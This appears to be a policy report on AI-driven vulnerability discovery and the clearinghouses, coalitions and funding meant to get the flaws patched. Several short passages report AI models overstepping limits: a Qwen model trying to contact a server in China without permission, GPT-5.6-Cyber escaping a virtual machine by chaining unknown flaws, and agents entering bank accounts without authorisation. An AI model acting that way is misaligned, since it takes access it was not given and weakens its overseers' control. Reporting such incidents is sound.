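As Luta Security argues, AI produces reports much faster than people can check them and fix the code. A clearinghouse can save maintainers a lot of checking time by merging duplicate reports. Suppose five companies each report the same 20 flaws in the image library. At an hour per report, the maintainer needs 100 hours to read and check all 100. If a clearinghouse merges them into 20 reports, this takes 20 hours, or less if the clearinghouse has already reproduced the flaws. The maintainer still has to write 20 patches, which takes as long as it did before.

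Merging duplicates may now be more useful than filtering out false reports. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated". He said companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. In Anthropic's test of its OSS Scanner, duplicates far outnumbered false findings.

A White House official said at the launch briefing that a joint government and industry team of engineers would help fix flaws as well as rank them. Nobody has said how large the team is, and it would have to be very large to clear the backlog. Anthropic alone had 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch in early November. If 50 engineers each fixed one a week, they would need about 89 weeks to finish, even if no new reports arrived.

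Gold Eagle will have to choose which flaws to prioritise. The government knows more than companies do about which systems foreign spies want to sabotage and which industries criminal gangs are attacking, so it can tell a maintainer which of 20 flaws to fix first. It can also advise operators who cannot install a patch. For example, a water utility whose controller is too old to update might be able to block the one network connection through which an attacker could reach the flaw. Lorenc thought that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it was "a really important role for the government".

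Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that small operators and town governments have the most to gain when others share the flaws they find, because they cannot search for flaws on their own. Moussouris agrees that a clearinghouse would have real value "if it is executed well". She advises the government to accept that one organisation can cover only a small part of the software that matters.

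### Reasons to stay out

Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who join it. Researchers outside it will keep choosing their own targets to scan and sending what they find directly to maintainers. Moussouris thinks a more realistic aim would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

Private organisations have also built their own schemes: the Linux Foundation has Akrites, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have Lightwell, and Chainguard has Athena. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at DHS, told Cybersecurity Dive it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give more resources to existing ones. Stamos went further and said there was "no need for the government to step in here", because the private sector was doing a great job. This overstates the private sector's record, given how few of Anthropic's reports have led to a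 known patch. CISA says Gold Eagle is meant to supplement private efforts, and Lorenc hopes that they will work together and agree on whom to tell about each flaw, and in what order. Until they do, a maintainer could get the same report from several clearinghouses, although all of them are meant to prevent such duplication.

A company also takes a legal risk when it reports its own unrepaired flaw, because a regulator or a customer's lawyer might later use the report to show that the company knew about the danger and did too little. Shane Barney, the security chief of Keeper Security, complained that the government had said little about protecting companies that report voluntarily. Barney pointed to the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose security chief US regulators later sued.

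The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats and defensive measures, and lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust rules. But it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, 11 weeks after the launch. The official at the launch briefing asked Congress to renew it and said that otherwise "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Wiley's lawyers noted wide support for renewal, but advised companies to check whether the law covered everything they would do through Gold Eagle, and to look for protection in the terms of participation in case it did not.

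Holding so many unrepaired flaws in one place also increases the danger of theft. Moussouris asked why anyone would "hack [more than a thousand] open-source projects" separately if one break-in would yield the flaws in all of them. Gold Eagle could reduce the damage by keeping full details only until a flaw is repaired, but the administration did not explain at launch how it would protect the data.

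Companies may worry about what the government will do with the flaws they report. Trump ordered the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, and an unrepaired flaw can help the NSA spy on foreign systems. Neither the order nor the launch statement includes a promise that intelligence agencies will not use the reported flaws. CSIS proposed that the government give up zero-days it finds while reviewing AI models, which would be a good rule for the clearinghouse too. The NSA would lose some opportunities to spy, but companies would have less reason to withhold their reports.

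Critics also object to the Treasury's leading role. Moussouris says that researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such history with the Treasury. There was some logic to choosing the Treasury, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos and it already works with them. The objection is somewhat weaker now that CISA manages the platform where the cases are handled.

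### The Cantwell and Rounds letter

In November, two senators still thought the country lacked a plan. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 17 November. Clayton leads the AI task force that Trump announced in October as the "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department manages Gold Eagle, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The senators had also sent Clayton a broader letter about AI safety and cyber defence in October.

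In the November letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the senators cited the PHP flaws, a run of attacks on Japanese companies, and reports from US banks that AI agents were getting into customers' accounts without authorisation. Some banks could not tell whether an agent was working for the customer or for a thief. They also mentioned a security test in which researchers at the AI company Cohere found that a Chinese Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission. The senators acknowledged that the test did not show malicious intent.

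The senators asked the task force to bring AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies together on two priorities. The first is to use AI to find flaws, test fixes and block attacks, and to get these tools to small businesses, hospitals and utilities as well as the largest technology companies. They also want ways to protect exposed systems until their owners can install patches. The second priority is to secure the AI agents used for defence. NIST would write standards for where agents may run, which systems they may reach and how people monitor them. AISI's accidents in July strengthen the case for such standards.

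Cantwell and Rounds also proposed a "national cyber defense grand challenge", building on ideas such as Operation Patchlight from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Participants would have to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting against it. NIST would develop independent ways to measure the speed and reliability of the fixes. This is a better test than anything the government has published about Gold Eagle, because finding more flaws would not be enough to pass it.

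The senators do not mention Gold Eagle. Four months after the White House announced "unprecedented" coordination, they wrote that "a coordinated national strategy" was missing. They asked for a plan that assigns responsibilities to agencies, sets measurable milestones and specifies the resources needed, but they did not suggest a sum. Clayton's task force could draw up such a plan, but Congress would have to fund anything beyond existing budgets.

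*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Clayton had not commented on the letter by the next day, and he has apparently not answered it publicly since. On the day the senators wrote, however, he told Fox Business that recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines came from the rush to patch. Institutions were taking systems down to install fixes, he said, and the systems were "not coming back as expected in all cases". He offered no figures, but if he is right, defenders are already patching quickly enough to disrupt essential services. Banks and airlines would then need Gold Eagle to identify patches that can wait for proper testing as much as those that are urgent.

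## Akrites and shared funding for open-source repair

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the private mailing list for security flaws in the Linux kernel "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were running the same AI tools over the same code and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting roughly 70.

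Coordinated disclosure produces duplicate reports. Companies that build the same library into their products all have a reason to scan it, and because each reports its findings privately, none can see the others' reports. The reports may also come with conflicting patches.

OpenSSL's load of reports grew almost eightfold, much faster than the public catalogue of flaws. The catalogue had 88,601 new records by 29 October, up 125% on the year before, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. Popular libraries probably attract more than their share of scanning, and many of the reports they receive never lead to a new record. The reports have also become harder to dismiss. The cURL project stopped paying for bug reports in January because so many were junk. In June it announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports during July so that its team could rest (Badhwar, 2026, *Open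 source carries the world*). By then, maintainers were struggling with large numbers of genuine findings.

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June to give maintainers one organisation to deal with instead of dozens. It has a shared team that checks reports and a single process for disclosing flaws. By August it had received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). If 30% of OpenSSL's 70 messages a month were also duplicates, removing them would leave 49, still more than five times the old load. Handling the rest requires paying people who can write and test repairs.

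### Where the money comes from

The Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding members of Akrites, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. They include the rival AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and several security companies that compete to sell repaired software. All of them depend on the same free code, and each could leave the repairs to the others. Akrites reduces this free-riding among its members by requiring each to lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership tier. Together, the founders must lend between 19 and 190 engineers. Companies that don't join still get the finished patches for free.

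Akrites' seed money comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that has made more than 70 grants for open-source security, totalling over $20 million. The foundation did not announce how much Akrites would get.

AI developers help to finance Alpha-Omega. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Alpha-Omega manages the money with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security standards and tools. AWS says Amazon's share was $2.5 million. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the total as a joint pledge by five companies, counting subsidiaries with their parents, so an equal split would be $2.5 million each. In April, Anthropic announced a $2.5 million donation to the same two bodies, which could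 be its share of the March grants or a separate gift.

These sums are modest. Alpha-Omega says it spent over $7 million last year, including more than $3.5 million on security engineers at large open-source foundations and $1.25 million on over 60 audits. At an assumed but plausible $200,000 per engineer per year, $12.5 million would pay for about 62 years of one engineer's work. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is nearly three times as large, but it provides usage credits, which cannot pay salaries.

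When the March grants were announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, warned that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing, and that overworked maintainers also needed help sorting the reports. Since May, Alpha-Omega has paid for some of that help by placing engineers in projects such as Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. The engineers check findings before passing them on and help write the fixes, according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*.

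### One flaw's route through Akrites

Suppose JPMorganChase finds the missing length check in the image library and reports it to Akrites. Robinson requires anyone who wants help with a flaw to submit a patch, so the bank must include one. The response team then ranks the report using priority lists that the members draw up. Reports from two commercial repair schemes, Athena and Lightwell, go ahead of others. The members therefore have a large say in which code gets attention first, and a library used by rural hospitals but not by any member could wait a long time.

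Next, the response team runs the demonstration exploit, tests the patch and uses AI to merge the report with any others about the same flaw. Everyone must keep the flaw secret until a date the team sets according to the image library's disclosure policy.

The library's maintainer decides whether to accept the patch. Francis Perron, the response team's director, says the default will be to check the flaw and finish a patch before disclosure, but also wants to involve maintainers early in developing the fix (Perron, 2026, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*). Once a project has a fix, Linux distributions, the groups that package free software for users, can receive it through an existing private mailing list and prepare their updates. Akrites publishes the details after the secrecy period ends and the maintainer accepts the patch.

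Some maintainers feared that Akrites would take over slow projects. Eli Schwartz, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, had heard that it would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" for any project that did not fix its flaws fast enough. In a message that Perez (2026) quoted on the same mailing list, Schwartz complained that companies were offering this instead of the financial support maintainers had lacked for 20 years. Wheeler (2026), a Linux Foundation employee who does not work on Akrites, replied that Akrites would take this role only for critical packages with no active maintainer.

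That answers the rumour, but it does not settle who decides that a maintainer is inactive. A volunteer who has not replied for three months may have abandoned the project or may just have 70 other messages to read. The rule could affect a lot of software, since Robinson estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. Schwartz's complaint about money also seems partly justified, because Alpha-Omega's grants are small.

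Robinson expected the Akrites platform to start accepting automated reports in September, but it is unclear whether it did. He said it could handle tens of thousands of reports and would produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. At 100 a day, it would take about 45 days to write a patch for each of the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November and that had no known fix. Maintainers would still have to review every patch, because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes.

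Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that starting and promoting such a project is much easier than handling disclosure on a large scale. Garrity wants to see public evidence of the flaws these schemes disclose.

### The claim that fewer than 5% are patched

Varun Badhwar, chief executive of founding member Endor Labs, said at the launch that "fewer than 5%" of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months had been patched. His company's blog post shows that the claim is based on Anthropic's results from Project Glasswing. The percentage depends heavily on which flaws one counts.

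| Known to be patched | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 97, by 22 May | 23,019 candidate flaws, most of them unchecked | 0.4% |
| 97, by 22 May | 1,726 confirmed flaws | 5.6% |
| 97, by 22 May | 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers | 6.1% |
| 629, by 2 November | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The number of confirmed flaws in May comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). By that count, Badhwar's figure was slightly too low, though the general point was right. The blog post's claim that over 90% of more than 6,000 serious flaws were validated is more misleading, because reviewers had checked only 1,752 of them and confirmed about 90% of those.

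Badhwar also had a commercial reason to emphasise a low repair rate. On the day of the launch, Endor Labs introduced a service that promises customers a tested fix for a new flaw within 24 hours, before the original project has one.

The security writer Bruce Schneier thought in June that there was "something fishy about the data", because Mythos had found so many flaws and almost none had been patched (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). This was partly because maintainers had had little time. The share of reported flaws with a patch has since doubled, and Anthropic's dashboard shows that by November maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, or 71%. They were evidently answering reports much faster than they could release patches.

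Even the newer repair rate applies to a small share of the flaws AI has found. The Hacker News reported in October that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans between April and October. The open-source repair rate is weak evidence of how many of the flaws the partners verified have been fixed, because many are in software the partners control and can fix themselves.

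A low repair rate does not mean that attackers are exploiting the unrepaired flaws. Garrity found that they had exploited only two of 300 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. But a flaw usually enters the catalogue around the time somebody fixes it, so the 300 may not be typical of the thousands still waiting for repair. The count may also miss attacks that nobody noticed.

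### Athena serves its members first

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, announced its own coalition, Athena, in mid-June. BNY and JPMorganChase had told the company that frontier models were finding more flaws in open-source packages than the banks could fix. Athena's members pool the flaws they find. Chainguard repairs them privately and gives members the patched software before the flaws become public. Athena then coordinates disclosure to the original projects.

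| | Akrites | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the fix | The reporter proposes it and the response team tests it | Chainguard |
| Who gets it first | The project's maintainer, then distributions preparing updates | Athena's members |
| Who pays | Members, through fees and engineers, with seed money from Alpha-Omega | Chainguard, and presumably its customers |

If Athena repaired the image library, a member bank could run the patched version while a hospital outside the scheme still used the vulnerable one. The hospital would have to wait for the library's maintainer to release a fix, then install it.

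Athena's defenders can reply that without the banks' money, the hospital might have no fix to wait for. Some members also run networks and security services, and they block attacks on a flaw before its disclosure, which protects their own customers as well. By early July, Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them high or critical. Processed vulnerabilities have not necessarily been repaired, so the number of fixes that have reached the original projects would better measure what outsiders gain.

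Chainguard and JPMorganChase belong to both Akrites and Athena, so the two coalitions are less like rivals than they appear in the table. Akrites is supposed to distribute Athena's fixes to the public, and it gives Athena's reports priority.

Far more money is available for repairs that paying customers want. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced 20,000 engineers and $5 billion for Lightwell, and that sum is 400 times the March grants to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. For its top-tier customers, Lightwell adapts a fix to the exact version of a package that they run. This work is expensive, and volunteers seldom have time for it. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, a group of banks, shares the cost of similar work and supports the repaired versions for 12 or 24 months. When Akrites steps in for a missing maintainer, it promises to fix only the latest version, so a small hospital on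 an older version might get nothing from Akrites until it could upgrade.

IBM has offered part of Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 charities and think tanks. It could do the same for hospitals and water utilities, which have more to lose from an attack.

### Who should know about a flaw first

Akrites' critics object that its members will learn of flaws before the public does. The founders defend this in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, on the grounds that an undisclosed flaw in widely used software is in effect a weapon. If Akrites published the flaw before a patch existed, every attacker could use it and ordinary users could do little. Keeping it secret briefly therefore protects even people who have never heard of Akrites.

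This works only while attackers do not know about the flaw. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, argues that flaws a language model can find are not really secret, so embargoes may just delay the fixes (Corbet). Someone replying to Corbet countered that once the easy flaws are gone, finding a serious one takes a person who knows the project well and can guide the model carefully.

Akrites' own figures support Corbet to some extent. If 30% of its reports are duplicates, people using similar tools often find the same flaws, and attackers can use those tools too. This is another reason to doubt the old estimate that rediscovery is rare. But some of the duplicates may come from a single company reporting a flaw twice, so 30% is not a rediscovery rate.

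Embargoes have already failed this way. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, and the people handling it agreed to keep it secret until 12 May while they prepared patches. On 7 May an outsider accidentally broke the embargo, so Kim disclosed the flaw before all the patches were ready, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

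Leaks are another danger, and they become more likely as more people know about a flaw. If each of 20 organisations had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. The founders make the same point in their letter to argue for one trusted place to coordinate. It is equally an argument for Akrites to show each flaw only to the engineers working on it, not to all its members.

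Immediate publication is still not better, because it would help every attacker who has no good model or has not looked at the image library, all at once. But the risk of rediscovery is a reason to keep embargoes short and to release a patch as soon as it is ready.

Athena is harder to defend on these grounds, because its members can protect themselves while everyone else remains exposed. Once the banks have a working patch, further secrecy gives them little extra protection, but a leak or rediscovery of the flaw could still hurt the hospital. An attacker who obtained the patched software could also use it to find the flaw. Chainguard could answer much of the objection by publishing how many days pass between a fix reaching Athena's members and reaching the original project.

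## OpenAI's $1 billion programme and its Foundation's resilience grants

In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help water utilities, local governments and other organisations with small security budgets defend themselves. That is 80 times what AI developers gave Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March, but most of it will come as discounted or free access to OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls the company and owns a large share of it, has separately pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks.

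OpenAI's $1 billion programme is easy to confuse with its Foundation's resilience grants. The grant directory Kindora lists the company's cybersecurity credits under the Foundation's name, and the Foundation also expects to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year.

| | OpenAI (the company) | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Main pledge | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Purpose | Cyber defence, especially of essential services | AI resilience and life sciences |
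| Form | Subsidised model use, training and technical help | Grants |
| Period | Six months from September 2026 | No timetable |

### From research grants to Daybreak

OpenAI's first fund for cyber defence, in 2023, was only $1 million. OpenAI offered it in increments of $10,000, as credits or money, favoured practical projects that would share their results, and refused to fund work on attacks. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* names two university groups among the recipients, one at Boston University working on models that find and fix flaws, and one at the University of California, Santa Cruz studying agents that respond to intruders on their own. In its first two years the programme reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, according to GrantExec's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

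On 5 February 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million, this time entirely in credits. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* reproduces OpenAI's update, which gives the new aim as "large-scale deployment of our models". On the same day OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives stronger abilities to users OpenAI has vetted more thoroughly.

The first credits went to four security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). By mid-April another 17 companies, including Goldman Sachs, Oracle and Bank of America, had signed up to Trusted Access. Five of them were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. At this stage both developers were mainly equipping companies that already had strong security teams.

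In its action plan of late April, OpenAI argued for a middle course between releasing cyber abilities to everyone and confining them to a few selected organisations, roughly as Anthropic was doing with Mythos. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls this "democratizing cyber defense". In May the company launched Daybreak, which lets verified defenders use its models for authorised security work.

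### Patch the Planet

By June, OpenAI had concluded that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started that month with Trail of Bits, therefore supplies people as well as models. An engineer asks an open-source project's maintainers where help would be most useful, then spends a week working on the project.

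The engineers check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the problem, remove duplicates, correct the severity and usually write the patch, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the engineers review findings because the company's models still produce many false positives. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, by contrast, sends out its reports unreviewed.

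One of the engineers' methods starts from flaws that are already public. A model reads the record of a flaw, works out the pattern behind it and searches other code for the same pattern. Other agents try to reject each candidate as false or as a duplicate, and an engineer confirms those that remain. For example, once somebody had published the missing length check in the image library, this method could look for the same omission in every other library that reads images.

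Another method compares programs that should behave the same way. Two encryption libraries that follow the same standard should give the same answer to the same input, so if they disagree, at least one may have a bug. Such comparisons used to take weeks or months, because engineers had to write code connecting each library to a common test. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote the connecting code, and the team had results within days.

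In the first week the engineers publicly proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web services, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving private reports. Some of the 37 accepted changes added tests or features rather than repairing vulnerabilities, and Trail of Bits thinks these may have been its best contributions.

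The week also gives a rough idea of what repairs cost. Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, to the week's work, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year, their labour cost about $100,000, or $2,700 for each accepted public change. At that rate, patching the 4,458 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported without a known fix would cost about $12 million. The real figure would probably be higher, because security consultants charge more than their salaries and fixing deep flaws takes longer than writing new tests, but it would still be a small fraction of $1 billion.

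Two undated counts show how the work has gone since.

| | OpenAI's count | Trail of Bits' count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 65 | 72 |
| Issues found | 1,885 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 661 | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 458 | 472 |

The figures come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* page and Trail of Bits's project page. By the larger count, which is presumably the later one, maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the issues, about twice the share of Anthropic's reported flaws with a known patch. The comparison somewhat favours Patch the Planet, because its maintainers applied for help and got an engineer for a week, and because some of its issues are easier to fix than a serious vulnerability.

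Even so, two-thirds of the issues still had no patch. Between the two counts, the number of issues grew by 170 and the number of patches by only 18. Some delay is normal for new findings, but issues are evidently still found faster than they are patched, even with engineers sent along with the models. One maintainer praised the "hundreds of actionable bug reports" the project now had, though handling that many reports also takes a great deal of work.

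Severity ratings also require human input. Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate everything as critical without guidance. Written instructions helped a lot. The Python encryption project pyca/cryptography already had a document stating what it does and does not try to protect against, and giving this to the models greatly reduced false reports. Any maintainer could write such a document in an afternoon without a grant.

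OpenAI's work also produced evidence about how often different people find the same flaw. During safety tests of GPT-5.5, its researchers found a flaw in Firefox. According to OpenAI, Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards prizes for breaking into up-to-date software, and contestants then withdrew five of the six planned attacks on Firefox. If they withdrew because they had relied on that flaw, several of them had found it independently. Contestants all study the same few popular programs, so this is an extreme case, but it adds to the doubts about the old rediscovery estimate.

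OpenAI says its support for open-source security totals $17 million in credits and direct help for Trail of Bits, Calif, Akrites and maintainers in general. It has not said how much of this goes to paying people.

### What the billion contains

OpenAI announced the $1 billion programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, on 3 September, just after joining more than 150 organisations in an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence. One passage of OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the sum as covering training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to models. Another describes it as $1 billion of subsidised access alone, which OpenAI wants organisations to use within six months, by early March 2027. Small utilities mainly need trained staff, so it matters to them whether the sum includes training.

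The programme starts in the United States and is for state and local governments, water and electricity companies, community and regional banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. They can use the models to read old code, investigate suspicious activity, decide which flaws are most urgent and test fixes. They have to apply, and OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access. The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that OpenAI had not defined which independent projects would qualify.

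Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, such as checking a firewall's settings. Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models to organisations OpenAI has approved for more sensitive work, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* describes Red as having almost no safeguards.

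A Red user therefore needs both honest intentions and the skill to contain the model. When Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to confine agents, the model escaped three times. The third time, it found three unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit. Few water utilities could supervise such a model safely, so Blue is the sensible tier for most of them.

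By the September launch, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. Later that month, OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access for protecting civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, so it has many uses for the tools and has staff who know how to use them.

### How much defenders have used

OpenAI appears not to have published how much of the $1 billion has been used. Steady use over the six months would be about $5.5 million a day, or about $500 million by the halfway point in early December.

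OpenAI said in June that it had subsidised 20 trillion tokens of code scanning, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. Those tokens would be worth about $17 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests, which was $85 per 100 million tokens. Using up $1 billion at that price would take nearly 60 times as many tokens, though the comparison is crude because prices vary between models. Organisations that are short of security staff are unlikely to use that many in six months unless contractors or automated services do most of the work.

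OpenAI is partly relying on such services. On launch day it announced more than 35 products and services from other companies with Daybreak models built in. This may be the most practical route for a small town, whose existing security contractor could use the models on its behalf.

OpenAI has published other figures, but they are weak evidence of progress. Utilities at its second meeting came from 40 states and together served more than half of the US population. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out, this measures attendance at a meeting. OpenAI also offered up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help, to states and utilities affected by the July attacks on water systems. SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Michigan received such an offer.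 OpenAI says the teams that accepted its help developed and confirmed fixes without interrupting the water supply, but it doesn't say how many teams or fixes there were.

### Price, cost and worth

The US Environmental Protection Agency counts about 50,000 community water systems, which supply the same people all year round. If OpenAI divided the full $1 billion equally among them, each would get $20,000, leaving nothing for the power companies, banks, local governments and volunteers who are also eligible.

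Still, at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, $20,000 would buy enough computing for about 235 full attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. But $20,000 is only the list price of the credits, which can differ greatly from what they cost OpenAI and from what they are worth to the utility.

The amount OpenAI spends to provide a dollar's worth of model use is not public. If it were 40 cents, covering electricity, chips and staff, $20,000 of credits would cost the company $8,000, and the full $1 billion would cost $400 million. The extra cost would be smaller if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. If they were fully booked, OpenAI would give up sales to paying customers, and the cost would approach the list price. Unused credits cost it almost nothing.

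Discounts further complicate valuing the credits at list price. A week after announcing the billion, OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to sell usage at half price to federal, state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says that every verified government body can buy Daybreak Blue at this discount until the end of 2028, while Red stays at full price. A town given Blue credits worth $20,000 at list price would have paid $10,000 for the same usage. "Subsidised" access could also mean that the customer pays part of the bill. If a bank pays half of a $10,000 bill, OpenAI could count its contribution as $5,000 or describe the whole $10,000 as subsidised access, and it has not said which it does.

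How much the credits help a utility depends on its staff. A large utility with its own security engineers might find and fix a serious weakness for a few hundred dollars of credits. At a small one, the person responsible for computers may also repair the pumps. The model might give that person a list of 50 suspected flaws in a control system that the utility bought from a supplier and cannot alter or switch off. The credits would then be of little use, and the days spent reading the list would be wasted. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that many of these organisations need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems.

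Cash can pay for such workers, or for equipment such as new controllers, which credits cannot buy. On 31 August the EPA (2026) announced $11.75 million in grants to ten water systems. San Diego is due to get $2.4 million to replace its programmable logic controllers, the type of device that attackers targeted in July, and Lake City in Florida about $190,000 to modernise its pump controls. Only these two projects mention cybersecurity in their descriptions. The other eight are mostly for generators, tanks, wells and other protection against storms, drought and fire. The programme also excludes systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, which make up most of the country's water systems.

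If OpenAI's $1 billion were cash, a fifth of it could in principle pay for an engineer to spend a week at every community water system in the United States. With each engineer making 50 visits a year, the 50,000 visits would take 1,000 engineers one year and cost $200 million at $200,000 per engineer. In a week, an engineer could list the controllers, take them off the public internet and turn on two-factor authentication. This is not a realistic alternative to OpenAI's plan, because nobody could hire 1,000 suitable engineers by March. The obstacles to this basic work are finding the people and organising the visits, not a lack of money.

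Government grants have been more flexible than credits but slower. In 2021 Congress created a cybersecurity grant programme for state and local governments. States have received almost $1 billion from it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*. They have used the money for measures such as two-factor authentication and planning. In testimony that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published in May, a witness asked that the programme stay flexible enough to pay for tools, processes and workforce. The witness expected that state security teams would more often have to protect systems themselves, because software makers would no longer have time to issue patches before attackers struck.

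### A pilot to supply the missing help

OpenAI recognises that access alone is not enough. Alongside its $1 billion programme, it announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), the warning service that lost its federal funding in 2025. The pilot gives a first group of public bodies and water systems access to Daybreak, training, and help with checking findings and arranging repairs.

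The Center for Internet Security (2026), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, plans to include organisations of different sizes, regions and levels of experience. That should help show whether AI is useful to a town with one technician or only to a state government with a security department. The centre will also publish guidance and lessons for others. Errol Weiss, the security chief of a similar organisation for healthcare, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could help bring essential protection to "the last mile" of hospitals.

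Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months, the same period OpenAI has set for using the $1 billion in credits. Unless the centre publishes its lessons early, they will arrive when most of the credits are supposed to be gone. OpenAI could solve this by extending the deadline. That would also help the organisations that most need the credits, because they will probably be the slowest to apply, get approval and train someone.

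### The Foundation's $25 billion

The Foundation could pay for staff and equipment directly. In October 2025, it pledged $25 billion for health research and AI resilience combined. It had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). It has not published how much will go to each cause.

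The fullest account of the resilience programme is an essay from mid-2026 by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. The programme has four areas:

- Biological resilience, to prevent engineered pandemics. It favours measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
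- Cyber resilience, to protect critical systems.
- The safety of AI models, including independent bodies to test them.
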